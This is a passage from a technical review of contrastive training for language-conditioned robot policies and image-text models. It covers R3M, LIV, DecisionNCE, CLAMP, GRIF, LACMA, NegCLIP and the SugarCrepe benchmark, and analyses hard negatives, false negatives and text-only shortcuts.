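Planning tests the match between language and images more directly, because their match score determines which movement the robot makes. Ma and colleagues used several models as rewards in Franka Kitchen, with the correct instruction and then with a random one. They started each search with a fixed movement that brings the arm close to the target object.

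| Success when planning in Franka Kitchen | Correct instruction | Random instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| LOReL | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| R3M, pretrained | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 16.1% | 0.0% |

Pretrained R3M did no worse with random instructions than with correct ones. Ma and colleagues explain that its score rises with the time between two frames, so any visible change tends to raise it. Since the arm is already next to the right object, disturbing whatever is nearby will sometimes complete the task. Comparing later frames with earlier ones has this weakness because the amount of change is enough to tell them apart, whatever the caption.

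Fine-tuning R3M with its own loss on the kitchen data removed the problem. One likely reason is that all five tasks share one kitchen, so negative clips from other tasks show the same scene and the model can no longer reject them by their setting. Fine-tuning also adapts the encoder to simulated images, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. A model that only matches keywords could also score zero under random instructions, since "open microwave" and "turn on stove" have no noun in common.

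On LOReL's own tasks, the fine-tuned LIV reward reached 55.2% and LOReL 47.9% when the planner searched once. With three rounds of search, as in the original LOReL experiments, LIV reached 57.8% and LOReL 55.4%. So when all the data came from one scene, large-scale video pretraining gave little advantage over a classifier trained only on that scene.

### DecisionNCE, comparing segments of video

Both R3M and LIV need one loss for the order of frames and another for captions. In *DecisionNCE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combine the two losses by treating captions as preferences. For the caption "open microwave", they assume that the clip it describes is preferable to a clip with any other caption. They call these preferences implicit because nobody has to rank the clips.

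They turn this assumption into a loss with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. If the segments σ⁺ and σ⁻ have total rewards R⁺ and R⁻ under the caption, the probability of preferring σ⁺ is

exp R⁺ / (exp R⁺ + exp R⁻).

The reward for one step is the increase in similarity between the image and the caption. Summed over a segment, the intermediate frames cancel, which leaves

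R = c(o_end, l) − c(o_start, l).

A second version, DecisionNCE-T, instead subtracts the features of the first frame from those of the last and compares the difference with the caption. Training maximises the preference for the correct segment over the other segments in a batch of 1,024, which gives a form of InfoNCE.

The model learns the order of frames from how segments are sampled. Training picks a random starting frame and a random later frame as the end. In a clip of ten frames, the tenth is the end about 28% of the time and the second only 1%, so training pulls later frames towards the caption more often. Reversing a segment also changes the sign of its score in both versions, which LOReL had to learn from reversed negatives.

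The negatives again come from other clips, usually in other settings, but subtraction makes the setting less useful for rejecting them. A kitchen that fits the caption equally well at the start and end of a clip adds nothing to R. This removes the easiest shortcut, but a model can still rely on which objects appear. As Li and colleagues point out, a clip called "open door" may not show a door in its first frame. A model can then get a high score by detecting that a door has come into view, even if nobody opens it.

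In Li and colleagues' examples, the reward usually falls over the course of a clip paired with the opposite instruction, such as "close" in place of "open". But it doesn't distinguish turning a heater or stereo on from turning it off, where the hand moves in almost the same way. The reward for "move drying rack out of sink" also has the wrong trend on a robot video. They trace this to EPIC-KITCHENS, where "move" usually means that an object leaves the centre of the view. In the robot video, the opposite happens. Along with the verb, the model had learned how objects usually move relative to the camera. The examples are individual reward curves, with no count of how often each kind of error occurs.

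As with LOReL, captions that differ only in wording count as different tasks, and Li and colleagues report that training is robust to the resulting false negatives. Larger batches contain more of them. If 1% of all clips showed someone opening a drawer, each such clip in a batch of 1,024 would appear alongside about ten others.

### DecisionNCE on robots

Li and colleagues tested imitation on five simulated Franka Kitchen tasks, with one, three or five demonstrations per task, and on nine tasks with a real robot arm, with about 100 demonstrations per task. DecisionNCE had the highest success rate in simulation for every number of demonstrations and outperformed the other representations on almost all the real tasks. They did not train a version without captions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from language.

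The real tasks include putting a red cup on a silver pan or on a red plate, and opening or closing a microwave. The two cup tasks differ only in the destination, so they are a reasonable start for a swap test. But a success rate for each task does not show whether the arm would have moved differently if only the instruction had changed. In the microwave tasks, the policy may be able to tell which task to do from whether the door is open or closed in the image, without using the instruction.

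When used as a reward for planning in Franka Kitchen without any robot training data, DecisionNCE succeeded in 10.1% of trials and DecisionNCE-T in 12.2%, compared with 5.4% for LIV, 3.6% for R3M and 1.6% for CLIP. These figures should be read cautiously because Ma and colleagues had found R3M ahead of LIV on the same five tasks, by 8.8% to 1.3%, using a planner that tried twice as many action sequences. In their experiment, R3M's reward also reached 12.1% with random instructions. Li and colleagues did not repeat that test, so a success rate of 12.2% does not by itself show that the reward depends on the instruction.

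### CLAMP adds actions

R3M, LIV and DecisionNCE are pretrained without actions, because human video contains none. Liu, Choromanski and colleagues (2026) include actions in *CLAMP* by using simulated robots. An existing VLA model produced about 554,000 successful episodes of 48 tabletop tasks. The team trained three encoders on these episodes: one for images that record depth and 3D position, one for text, and one for the robot's recent actions.

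The loss applies the binary cross-entropy from the first section to every pair in a batch, using the scaled and shifted similarity of two feature vectors as the score. Liu and colleagues average this loss over image–text, image–action and text–action pairs. The text–action pairs directly compare words with the arm's actions, which R3M, LIV and DecisionNCE cannot do.

However, the text also includes more than a command such as "place the can opener in the left compartment of the caddy". After the command, it lists the name and coordinates of every object and a number for the progress of the task. The negatives are the other examples in the batch, which show similar simulated tables but seldom the same objects in the same places. An image encoder that captures object positions can therefore reject most wrong texts by their coordinates, and the command probably adds little.

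After pretraining, Liu and colleagues discard the text encoder and fine-tune a separate policy on 4,500 demonstrations of each simulated task. Success averaged 88% over six tasks, compared with 67% for the same kind of policy pretrained on the same data without CLAMP's encoders. On five real tasks with 10 trials each, CLAMP fully succeeded in 34 of 50 trials, compared with 16 for a policy without this pretraining.

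The text contributed almost nothing to these gains. When Liu and colleagues left it out of pretraining, success rose by 0.7 points on one simulated task, fell by 2.0 on another and did not change on a third. With 150 trials per task, the 2.0-point fall is three trials. They conclude that text improves performance and mention a more noticeable benefit in informal real-robot trials, but the simulation results do not support that conclusion. By comparison, removing the virtual views from the robot's wrists lowered success by up to 28.6 points.

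CLAMP's tests cannot measure instruction following, because the finished policies take no instruction. Two of the simulated tasks would have suited a test of it. Both start with the same six kinds of object on the table, but one policy has to put the can opener in the left caddy and the other has to put the screwdriver in the right caddy. A single policy for both tasks would have had to use the instruction to choose between them.

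## GRIF and LACMA, negatives from the same scene or task

R3M, LIV and DecisionNCE took their wrong captions from other clips, which usually showed other rooms. GRIF (Goal Representations for Instruction Following) also began with random negatives, but changed how it filled its training batches because the model was learning to recognise scenes instead of tasks.

GRIF (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023, *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*) trains one policy that accepts either a goal image or a sentence, by turning both into the same kind of vector. Its dataset has about 54,000 recordings of a robot arm in toy kitchens, at sinks and on tabletops, but only 7,000 came with an instruction. The policy can still learn movement from the other 47,000, because the last image of any recording shows a goal that the robot reached.

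### Matching an instruction to a change

An instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, so GRIF, like LOReL, compares it with two images. One encoder turns the instruction l into a vector f(l), and another turns the start image s₀ and the goal image g into a vector h(s₀, g). Both start from CLIP, whose image encoder normally takes a single image. Myers and colleagues duplicated the weights of that encoder's first layer and halved them, so that it accepts two stacked images and keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

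If C(s₀, g, l) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the loss for one recording is

−log [ exp(C(s₀, g, l)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(C(s₀ʲ, gʲ, l)/τ) ] − log [ exp(C(s₀, g, l)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(C(s₀, g, lʲ)/τ) ].

Each sum covers the correct pair and the negatives, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss applies InfoNCE in both directions. The first term trains the model to pick the right change for an instruction, and the second trains it to pick the right instruction for a change.

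In the main version, Myers and colleagues then freeze both encoders and train a policy π(a | s, z) by imitation. The task vector z can be h(s₀, g) for any recording, and it can also be f(l) for recordings with an instruction. If the two vectors agree, an instruction can also invoke a skill the policy learned from goal images. If the encoders have only learned which sentences belong to which scene, the sentence vector does not specify which of the scene's tasks to do.

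### Half of each batch from one scene

In an ordinary batch, most examples come from different scenes. According to the appendix to the GRIF paper, the model would then learn to distinguish tasks just by the objects that appear. He and Myers (2023) report observing this in a later article, also called *Goal representations for instruction following*. With negatives drawn uniformly from the dataset, the representations often matched instructions to goals from the same scene regardless of the task, as expected from the chain rule.

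Their remedy needs no scene labels. Each batch of 256 contains 128 recordings in shuffled order and 128 in the order the dataset stores them. Recordings from the same scene are stored next to each other, so most of the second 128 share a scene.

He and Myers say that up to half the negatives then come from the same scene. This is true for a recording in the stored-order half of the batch, where up to 127 of its 255 negatives can be from its scene. A recording in the shuffled half has few negatives from its own scene, so the average over the batch is closer to a quarter.

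A rough estimate of the effect on the loss assumes that the labelled recordings divide evenly among the dataset's 24 environments. In an ordinary batch, about 11 others then share a recording's environment, and a model that recognises only the environment can lower the loss in each direction from log 256 = 5.55 to about 2.4. For a recording in the stored-order half, about 132 others share its environment, and the same model can lower the loss only to about 4.9. To lower it further, the model has to tell apart tasks in the same environment.

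### Fifteen instructions on a real robot

Myers and colleagues tested GRIF on 15 instructions in three scenes, with 10 trials per instruction in scenes A and B and 5 in scene C. They call the instructions unseen, although He and Myers say that some are new combinations and others are well represented in the training data.

Of the four baselines, LCBC imitates only the 7,000 labelled recordings, while the other three also learn from the unlabelled ones. LLfP trains one policy on both sentences and goal images, with no loss that aligns the two. The version of BC-Z used here adds a loss that pulls each sentence towards its own recording, but has no negatives. The last baseline uses R3M's frozen features for the goal image.

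| Scene | Instruction | GRIF | BC-Z | LLfP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put the yellow bell pepper on the cloth | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| A | Move the pan to the front | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| A | Put the pan on the towel | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| A | Move the bell pepper to the left of the table | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| A | Put the bell pepper in the pan | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| A | Put the knife on the purple cloth | 70% | 0% | 20% |
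| A | Place the knife in front of the microwave | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| A | Move the pan in front of the cloth | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | Put the mushroom in the metal pot | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | Put the spoon on the towel | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| B | Place the metal pot on top of the blue towel | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| C | Move the towel to the left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | Move the towel to the front | 100% | 100% | 100% |
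| C | Move the towel next to the cans | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| C | Move the towel next to the microwave | 100% | 80% | 20% |

GRIF succeeded in 103 of 130 trials, BC-Z in 52 and LLfP in 34. LCBC and R3M failed every time. Scene A has eight instructions for the same four objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have done badly. GRIF succeeded in 59 of 80 trials there.

Two of the instructions in scene A come close to a swap test for relations. "Put the pan on the towel" and "move the pan in front of the cloth" refer to the same two objects, since the scene has only one towel. GRIF succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on the first instruction and 6 of 10 on the second, so it evidently responded to more than the nouns. BC-Z succeeded in 9 and 0, about what a policy would score if it put the pan on the towel whenever an instruction mentioned both.

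That still doesn't show binding, because the policy could tell the two instructions apart by the word "front" alone. No test reversed the roles, for example with "move the cloth in front of the pan". "In front of the microwave" is even weaker evidence, because the knife had to end up in the top-left quadrant of the table and the policy could have learned the whole phrase as the name of that place.

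The robot didn't need to understand the colours and materials in the instructions, because each scene had only one towel, one pepper and one pot. Training may even have taught it to treat some of these words as equivalent. Myers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write five paraphrases of each instruction, and in their example the "metal pot" becomes an "iron cauldron" and a "tin pot". Such paraphrases help with synonyms, but they could lead the robot to confuse an iron pot with a tin one in a kitchen that has both.

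### No test of the sampling rule

Myers and colleagues also removed parts of GRIF one at a time and repeated the tests in scene A. The table shows their results added up by task.

| Successful trials in scene A | All eight instructions, out of 80 | The two with "in front of", out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 59 | 13 |
| Alignment and policy trained together | 57 | 15 |
| No unlabelled recordings | 38 | 7 |
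| No start image | 33 | 5 |
| No alignment loss | 33 | 0 |
| No CLIP | 6 | 3 |

Without the alignment loss, successful trials with "in front of" fell from 13 to 0, while those on the other six instructions fell only from 46 to 33 out of 60. This is the best evidence in the paper that contrastive training helped with spatial relations. The encoders in the version without the loss also changed during policy training, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, since the version that trained alignment and policy together did well.

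The results without CLIP are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. Its text describes the version without the start image as an almost complete failure, but the results by task show 33 successes for that version and 6 for the one without CLIP. The columns for the two versions may be swapped. With either figure, the version without CLIP has no clear advantage over BC-Z, which uses the same kinds of encoder without negatives and succeeded in 27 of the 80 trials. Wrong instructions seem to have helped mainly when combined with CLIP's pretraining.

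None of these versions trains the alignment loss on ordinary batches, so the evidence for same-scene negatives is what the researchers observed while developing GRIF, which they reported without numbers.

Two related papers do measure the effect of choosing negatives. *EgoVLPv2* (2023), a model of first-person video, adds visually similar clips from the same surroundings as negatives. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by about two points on a test of telling apart clips from the same video. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a robot policy by contrasting successful and failed runs of a task. Choosing the failed runs at random, instead of matching them by progress and appearance, lowered the success rate by 7.4 points on the RoboTwin benchmark and 2.9 on LIBERO. Its negatives are failed runs rather than wrong instructions, but its explanation resembles GRIF's: random pairs differ in layout and progress,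 so the loss trains the model to pick up incidental differences.

Myers and colleagues also tested the encoders without a robot. Given a new instruction, the model had to rank the correct pair of start and goal images among the top five of 256. It did so 86% of the time after training on 7,000 annotations, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000. They point out that with 3,000 it still outperformed every reduced version of the model. This shows that the alignment needs few labels, but it is a weak test of whether the model relies on the shortcut. If the 256 candidates came evenly from 24 environments, a model that recognised only the environment would succeed almost half the time. Ranking candidates from a single scene would have been more informative.

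GRIF's lead over LCBC also narrows with more labels. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) retrained both on more than 50,000 recordings with 72,000 language annotations. On three one-step drawer tasks, GRIF succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and LCBC in 7. GRIF failed every trial on most multi-step tasks, such as putting corn on a plate and then sushi in a pot. The paper does not say whether the retrained GRIF kept its same-scene batches.

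### LACMA, contrasting the steps of a task

In *LACMA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took their hard negatives from other steps of the same task. They worked in ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent receives an overall goal and a written instruction for each step. They started with the Episodic Transformer, an existing agent that completed 34.7% of tasks in familiar rooms. When they gave it only the goal, it still completed 22.0%. They suspected that it had memorised what to do from what it saw.

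Let zₜ be the network's state vector at time t, from which it predicts the next action, and wₙ its vector for instruction n. If the agent is carrying out step p(t), LACMA adds the loss

−Σₜ log [ exp(⟨zₜ, w_p(t)⟩/τ) / Σₙ exp(⟨zₜ, wₙ⟩/τ) ],

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The candidates are the correct step, the other steps of the same task and steps of other tasks. In a task that involves slicing a potato, heating a slice and putting it on the counter, every step concerns the same potato in the same kitchen, so recognising either is not enough to pick the right one.

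The steps from other tasks probably contribute little. The network receives all the current task's instructions when it computes zₜ, so it can reject a sentence from another task by comparing it with those instructions, without using the camera. Rejecting steps from the same task requires information about what the agent is doing, but knowing roughly how far the task has progressed may be enough, because the steps come in a fixed order.

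Yang and colleagues saw the gap between sentences and motor commands as a second obstacle. For example, "take a half step left" corresponds to turning left, moving ahead, turning right and moving ahead again. They defined ten *meta-actions*, common patterns of actions such as "step left" or "turn around", and used dynamic programming to find the shortest series of patterns that reproduces each recording. This reduces about 50 actions to about 10 patterns. The agent first learns to predict the patterns, then the individual actions from its own predicted patterns. Both stages use the contrastive loss.

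LACMA completed 9.2% of the test tasks in rooms absent from training, compared with 4.7% for the Episodic Transformer. The Episodic Transformer completed 3.5% of the 821 validation tasks in unseen rooms, or 5.0% with the contrastive loss, 2.7% with meta-actions and 8.2% with both. The gain from the contrastive loss alone is about 12 tasks, which could be chance. When meta-actions are also used, the loss adds about 45 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues did not train a version with only one kind of negative, so, as with GRIF, we don't know how much the hard negatives help.

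LACMA depends more on its instructions. Without the step instructions, its success rate fell to zero in both familiar and unseen rooms. But part of that fall may come from the unfamiliar input, since LACMA was trained to match its state vectors to step instructions. Yang and colleagues also altered the instructions and measured how effectively the agent's output changed in response. LACMA scored about 79% and the Episodic Transformer about 48%. The paper does not describe the alterations or say whether the new actions were correct, so these scores are evidence that LACMA is sensitive to language, but not that it understands it.

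### Harder negatives and more false ones

Two recordings stored next to each other may show the same task because, as Lian and colleagues noted, operators often repeat a task several times before changing the scene. The description of GRIF's sampling includes no step that removes these repeats.

Suppose a task occurs ten times in a row among the 7,000 labelled recordings. An ordinary batch of 256 that includes one of these recordings contains, on average, only 0.33 of its nine repeats. GRIF's stored-order half usually contains most of them, and each is a false negative. If all nine are present and the sentences don't distinguish them, the best possible model gives the labelled match a probability of 1/10, and the loss cannot fall below log 10 = 2.30. This tie does little damage by itself. The danger is that when ten annotators word the same task differently, the model can lower its loss by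 memorising which wording goes with which incidental detail, such as where in the pot the mushroom landed.

Image datasets show the same pattern. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that the hardest 5% of negatives shared a label with the image they were compared with more often than the easy ones did. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025), in *FALCON*, measured the rate of false negatives while training models on images and captions. The rate rose substantially when they chose the most similar candidates as negatives, and declined during training when they chose from the less similar half.

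A common remedy is to flag likely false negatives with a pretrained model. Kim and colleagues found that with a badly chosen threshold, up to 60% of the negatives could still be false, partly because the pretrained model gave low scores to some correct but complex descriptions. For robots, a filter can also discard true negatives. One that ignores word order would treat "blue block on red block" as a correct description of a red block on a blue one, and would discard the negative that teaches binding.

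Kim and colleagues instead train a small network to set how hard the negatives are for each example. They reward it when a batch improves the main model's ability to fill in missing words of a caption. Rewarding it for a low contrastive loss made training worse, since the network could lower the loss by picking easy negatives.

Another option is to count similar clips as correct matches. *Egocentric Video-Language Pretraining* (2022) uses clips less than a minute away in the same video as negatives, and treats clips as matches if their descriptions share nouns and verbs. This prevents many false negatives. In a robot dataset, however, it would make "put the red cup on the blue plate" a match for "put the blue cup on the red plate", which would reward keyword matching.

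*Robota-Embed* (2026), a model trained on robot and human recordings, selects negatives more strictly. It masks invalid pairs, then picks the most similar remaining candidate that conflicts with the correct one in task, object or action. The negatives can then be very similar to the correct candidate without being false negatives, provided the labels record the relevant conflict. A reversed relation between two objects would need its own label, and somebody would have to record the reversed task or edit the instruction word by word.

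## Edited instructions and captions as negatives

Editing an instruction takes much less work than recording the opposite task. A program can turn a correct instruction into a hard negative for the same recording by changing "left" to "right", exchanging two nouns or reordering the steps. This works even in scenes where operators performed only one task. The edited instruction keeps most or all of the original words, so a model can't easily reject it by matching keywords.

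Researchers developed the method mainly on navigation instructions and image captions. The experiments from 2021 to 2024 used models that are small by today's standards, so their accuracy figures are outdated. In 2025 and 2026, researchers are still studying the problems those experiments uncovered.

### Wrong directions through a building

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score how well an instruction matches a route. They used Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through photographed homes with human-written instructions. They made negatives by altering correct instructions in three ways. A *direction swap* replaces a word such as "left" or "inside" with an alternative. An *entity swap* exchanges the things named, so that "exit the bedroom" and "enter the bathroom" become "exit the bathroom"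 and "enter the bedroom". A *phrase swap* removes or repeats part of the instruction, or shuffles every sentence except the last.

They also asked people to follow the instructions in a simulator. People reached the goal in 75.1% of attempts with the original instructions, 62.6% after a phrase swap, 58.9% after a direction swap and 51.3% after an entity swap. People can recover from a mistake by looking around, so reaching the goal does not prove that an altered instruction was correct. But some alterations are harmless. Removing one of several steps may leave a shorter instruction that is still true, which makes it a false negative.

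The scorer has two encoders. One reads the instruction, and the other reads the panoramic images along the route together with the directions of travel. The score Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for instruction i and route j. For a batch of N pairs, some of them altered, the loss is

L = L_C + (1/N) Σᵢ L_cls(Sᵢᵢ).

The classification loss L_cls trains the model to predict whether each pair is genuine. Its best version multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so pairs the model already classifies well count for less. The contrastive loss L_C is InfoNCE in both directions. It skips altered pairs and uses the rest of the batch as negatives. An altered instruction is therefore compared with its own route almost only in the classification loss. In the contrastive loss, it is usually a negative for some other route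 and is easy to reject.

Zhao and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random good match scores higher than a random bad one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column of the table shows how well the scorer separates good instructions from machine-written ones that most people could not follow.

| Alterations used in training | Direction swaps | Entity swaps | Phrase swaps | Unaltered instructions, good or bad |
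|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Direction swaps | 89.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Entity swaps | 70.3% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
| Phrase swaps | 70.1% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| All three | 85.1% | 88.6% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| All three, plus altered routes | 84.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 73.7% |

Training on one kind of alteration hardly helped in detecting the others. Phrase swaps stayed the hardest to detect, perhaps partly because more of them are harmless. People also coped best with phrase swaps.

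Detecting alterations is also a different skill from judging unaltered instructions. In an earlier version of the scorer, the classification loss alone gave 84% to 91% on the three swaps but only 59.2% on unaltered instructions. The contrastive loss alone gave 70% to 75% on the swaps and 68.7% on unaltered instructions. A scorer may detect some alterations, such as a repeated sentence, from the text alone.

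Adding correct rewordings helped more than adding altered instructions. Zhao and colleagues translated instructions into another language and back, then used the results as extra positive examples. This raised the score on unaltered instructions from 68.3% to 72.2%. They then used the trained scorer to choose machine-written instructions for training a navigation policy. That policy did better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen instructions.

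### Shuffled steps in a navigation policy

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, added contrastive losses to the policy's own training. For one loss, they split an instruction into steps, then shuffled or repeated the steps to make negatives. The loss pulls the instruction's vector towards those of its rewordings and pushes it away from those of these negatives and other instructions.

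This loss compares text only with text. It can teach the language encoder to represent the order of the steps, but the policy still has to learn from its imitation and reinforcement losses how that order relates to movement. Liang and colleagues also discard likely false negatives, which they define as negatives whose cosine similarity to the instruction exceeds 0.75. As with the filters in the previous section, this filter could remove the shuffled instructions if the encoder ignores the order of steps.

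The instruction loss raised success from 57.2% to 61.0% in buildings absent from training. Adding similar losses for routes and single steps raised success to 62.1%. Liang and colleagues did not test the shuffled negatives separately from the rewordings and random negatives in the same loss, so how much the shuffled negatives contributed is unknown.

Results on R4R, a benchmark that joins Room-to-Room routes end to end, cast doubt on whether the policy learned much about order. Success in new buildings rose from 41.2% to 44.4%, but one measure of how closely the agent kept to the described route stayed at 39.6%, and another rose only from 36.8% to 37.4%.

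### ARO and retrieval without word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark for image-text models. The relation test has 23,937 cases, in which the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test has 28,748 cases that swap two attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The order tests use captions from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

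CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing gives 50%. Weaknesses varied between models, and BLIP, for instance, reached 88% on attributes but only 59% on relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say such models behave like *bags of words*, meaning they detect which words occur but make little use of how the words fit together.

The first section's experiment with scrambled captions tested retrieval, the task of matching captions to images. When all the words in each COCO caption were shuffled, BLIP still ranked the right image first among 5,000 for 50.5% of captions, down from 63.5%. CLIP fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. Both drops are substantial, but guessing would give 0.02%.

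A rough calculation shows why so much accuracy remains. Suppose a caption names three things, each of which independently appears in 5% of images. The expected number of other images containing all three is 5,000 × 0.05³, or about 0.6, so the nouns alone nearly identify the image.

### How NegCLIP trains on swapped captions

The first section mentioned a version of CLIP trained on captions with swapped words. This model, NegCLIP, starts from CLIP and continues training on COCO. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption, and every image also brings one of its three most similar images into the batch. For image xᵢ with caption lᵢ, and with l⁻ for the altered captions, the loss is

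−log [ exp s(xᵢ, lᵢ) / ( Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, lⱼ) + Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, lⱼ⁻) ) ].

In the other direction, where the model picks an image for each caption, the altered captions are absent because no image matches them.

To separate the effect of the negatives from that of further training, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a control on COCO without them.

| Accuracy on ARO | Guessing | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
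|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| COCO order | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Flickr30k order | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

(The paper's text gives 63% as CLIP's score on relations, but its tables list that figure for the control.) Ordinary contrastive training made the control worse at recognising the correct word order, which fits the argument that this loss does little to teach a model to use word order. NegCLIP lost little performance elsewhere. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, was 72%, against 74% for the control.

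NegCLIP scored 50%, the same as guessing, on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which are among the most useful relations for a robot to know. The average for relations hides this failure because it gives each of the 48 relations equal weight, although these two make up 65% of the relation cases. NegCLIP's average over cases could not exceed 68% even if it got every other relation right.

Accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%, while accuracy on "in front of" rose from 54% to 75%. Guessing would score about 50%, so it cannot explain the 29%. NegCLIP may give higher scores to captions whose nouns are in a familiar order, whatever the image shows. The control also fell on "behind", to 34%, so this bias probably comes mostly from COCO's captions rather than the negatives.

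### Errors visible in the text alone

A reader can reject a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this shortcut with two models that never receive the image. One rates how plausible a sentence is and the other checks its grammar. By choosing the caption with the higher rating, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO.

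The ideal score from the first section shows how the same clue affects training. Let p be the distribution of genuine pairs of recording x and sentence l, and q that of pairs with an edited sentence. If both are equally common, the ideal score under binary cross-entropy is

log [ p(x, l) / q(x, l) ] = log [ p(l) / q(l) ] + log [ p(x | l) / q(x | l) ].

The first term depends only on the text. If an edited sentence is never correct, p(l) is zero and the ideal score is minus infinity for every recording. A network can then reject every edited sentence from the text alone, without learning anything about binding.

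When a dataset shows robots stacking red blocks on blue ones and blue blocks on red ones, each instruction is correct for some recordings and wrong for others. The wording alone may then give no clue, so the model has to use the robot's behaviour. Editing adds wrong instructions without adding recordings that match them, so the model may learn to reject them by their wording alone. This risk depends on the domain, since "put the drawer in the bowl" is absurd while "put the blue block on the red block" is as plausible as its reverse. But even a plausible sentence can become a clue if it occurs only as a negative.

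Hsieh and colleagues built a benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove these clues. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed those that still fitted the image. For each remaining pair, the researchers measured how much the two text-only models preferred the correct caption, then discarded pairs until the models preferred the wrong caption as often as the correct one. On the resulting 7,512 examples, both text-only models score about 50%.

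NegCLIP's advantage over a control fine-tuned without negatives shrank accordingly. On swapped captions made by the older methods, NegCLIP scored 94.4% and the control scored 68.8%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, they scored 75.3% and 70.8%, while people scored 99.5%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had mostly learned to exploit clues in the text. It still leads by 4.5 points, so some of what it learned probably concerned the image. Hsieh and colleagues' filtering guarantees balance only for the two text models they used, and other clues may remain.

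### Correct rewordings that models reject

If every altered caption in training is wrong, a model can learn to treat any alteration as an error. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) with *hard positives*, which are captions changed slightly but still true. For "cutting board next to pan", the wrong version is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". For swaps, the hard positive reorders the objects but keeps each attribute with its object, as in "the open door and the crouched cat".

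A model passes the usual test if it scores the original caption above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues also required it to score the hard positive above the wrong one. Random guessing passes this stricter test 33.3% of the time, while people pass it 97% of the time on replacements and 100% on swaps. One of the models they tested, DAC-LLM, was trained on captions written by a language model and on negatives with replaced words.

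| Accuracy | Replaced words, usual test | Replaced words, with hard positive | Swapped words, usual test | Swapped words, with hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |

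DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP on replaced words drops from 26 points to 2. Its average score was 0.160 for the original caption, 0.134 for the wrong one and 0.131 for the correct rewording, so it penalised harmless changes slightly more than harmful ones. A robot's reward model with this fault could reject correct behaviour because a user said "grab" where the training data had "pick up".

Still, the drop between the two tests exaggerates the damage, because the stricter test requires models to meet two conditions instead of one. On that test, five of the seven earlier models trained on hard negatives beat CLIP on replaced words, and six beat it on swapped words. Hard negatives usually improved the models, but by much less than the standard test suggests.

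To fix this, Kamath and colleagues also train on hard positives, one written by a language model for each of 591,753 COCO captions. In the formula above, this raises p(l) for sentences that look edited, so looking edited becomes weaker evidence of an error. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, accuracy on the stricter test rose by 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 points for swapped words. The benefit did not carry over between kinds of change, since a model trained only on swapped positives did poorly on replaced words, and vice versa.

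It is less certain that looser paraphrases help. Kamath and colleagues say that adding them makes a model more sensitive to harmless changes. They compare versions of a model called SVLC with and without paraphrases, counting how often each ranks the wrong caption between the two correct ones. With paraphrases, this rate fell from 39.9% to 29.8% for replaced words but rose from 20.8% to 22.8% for swapped words, so the figures support the claim only for swaps.

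### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Small edits remain difficult for recent CLIP-style models. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) reports a test in which a language model replaces one word in a long caption. Long-CLIP, an earlier model for long captions, ranked the correct version higher 54.0% of the time and HyFL-CLIP did so 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

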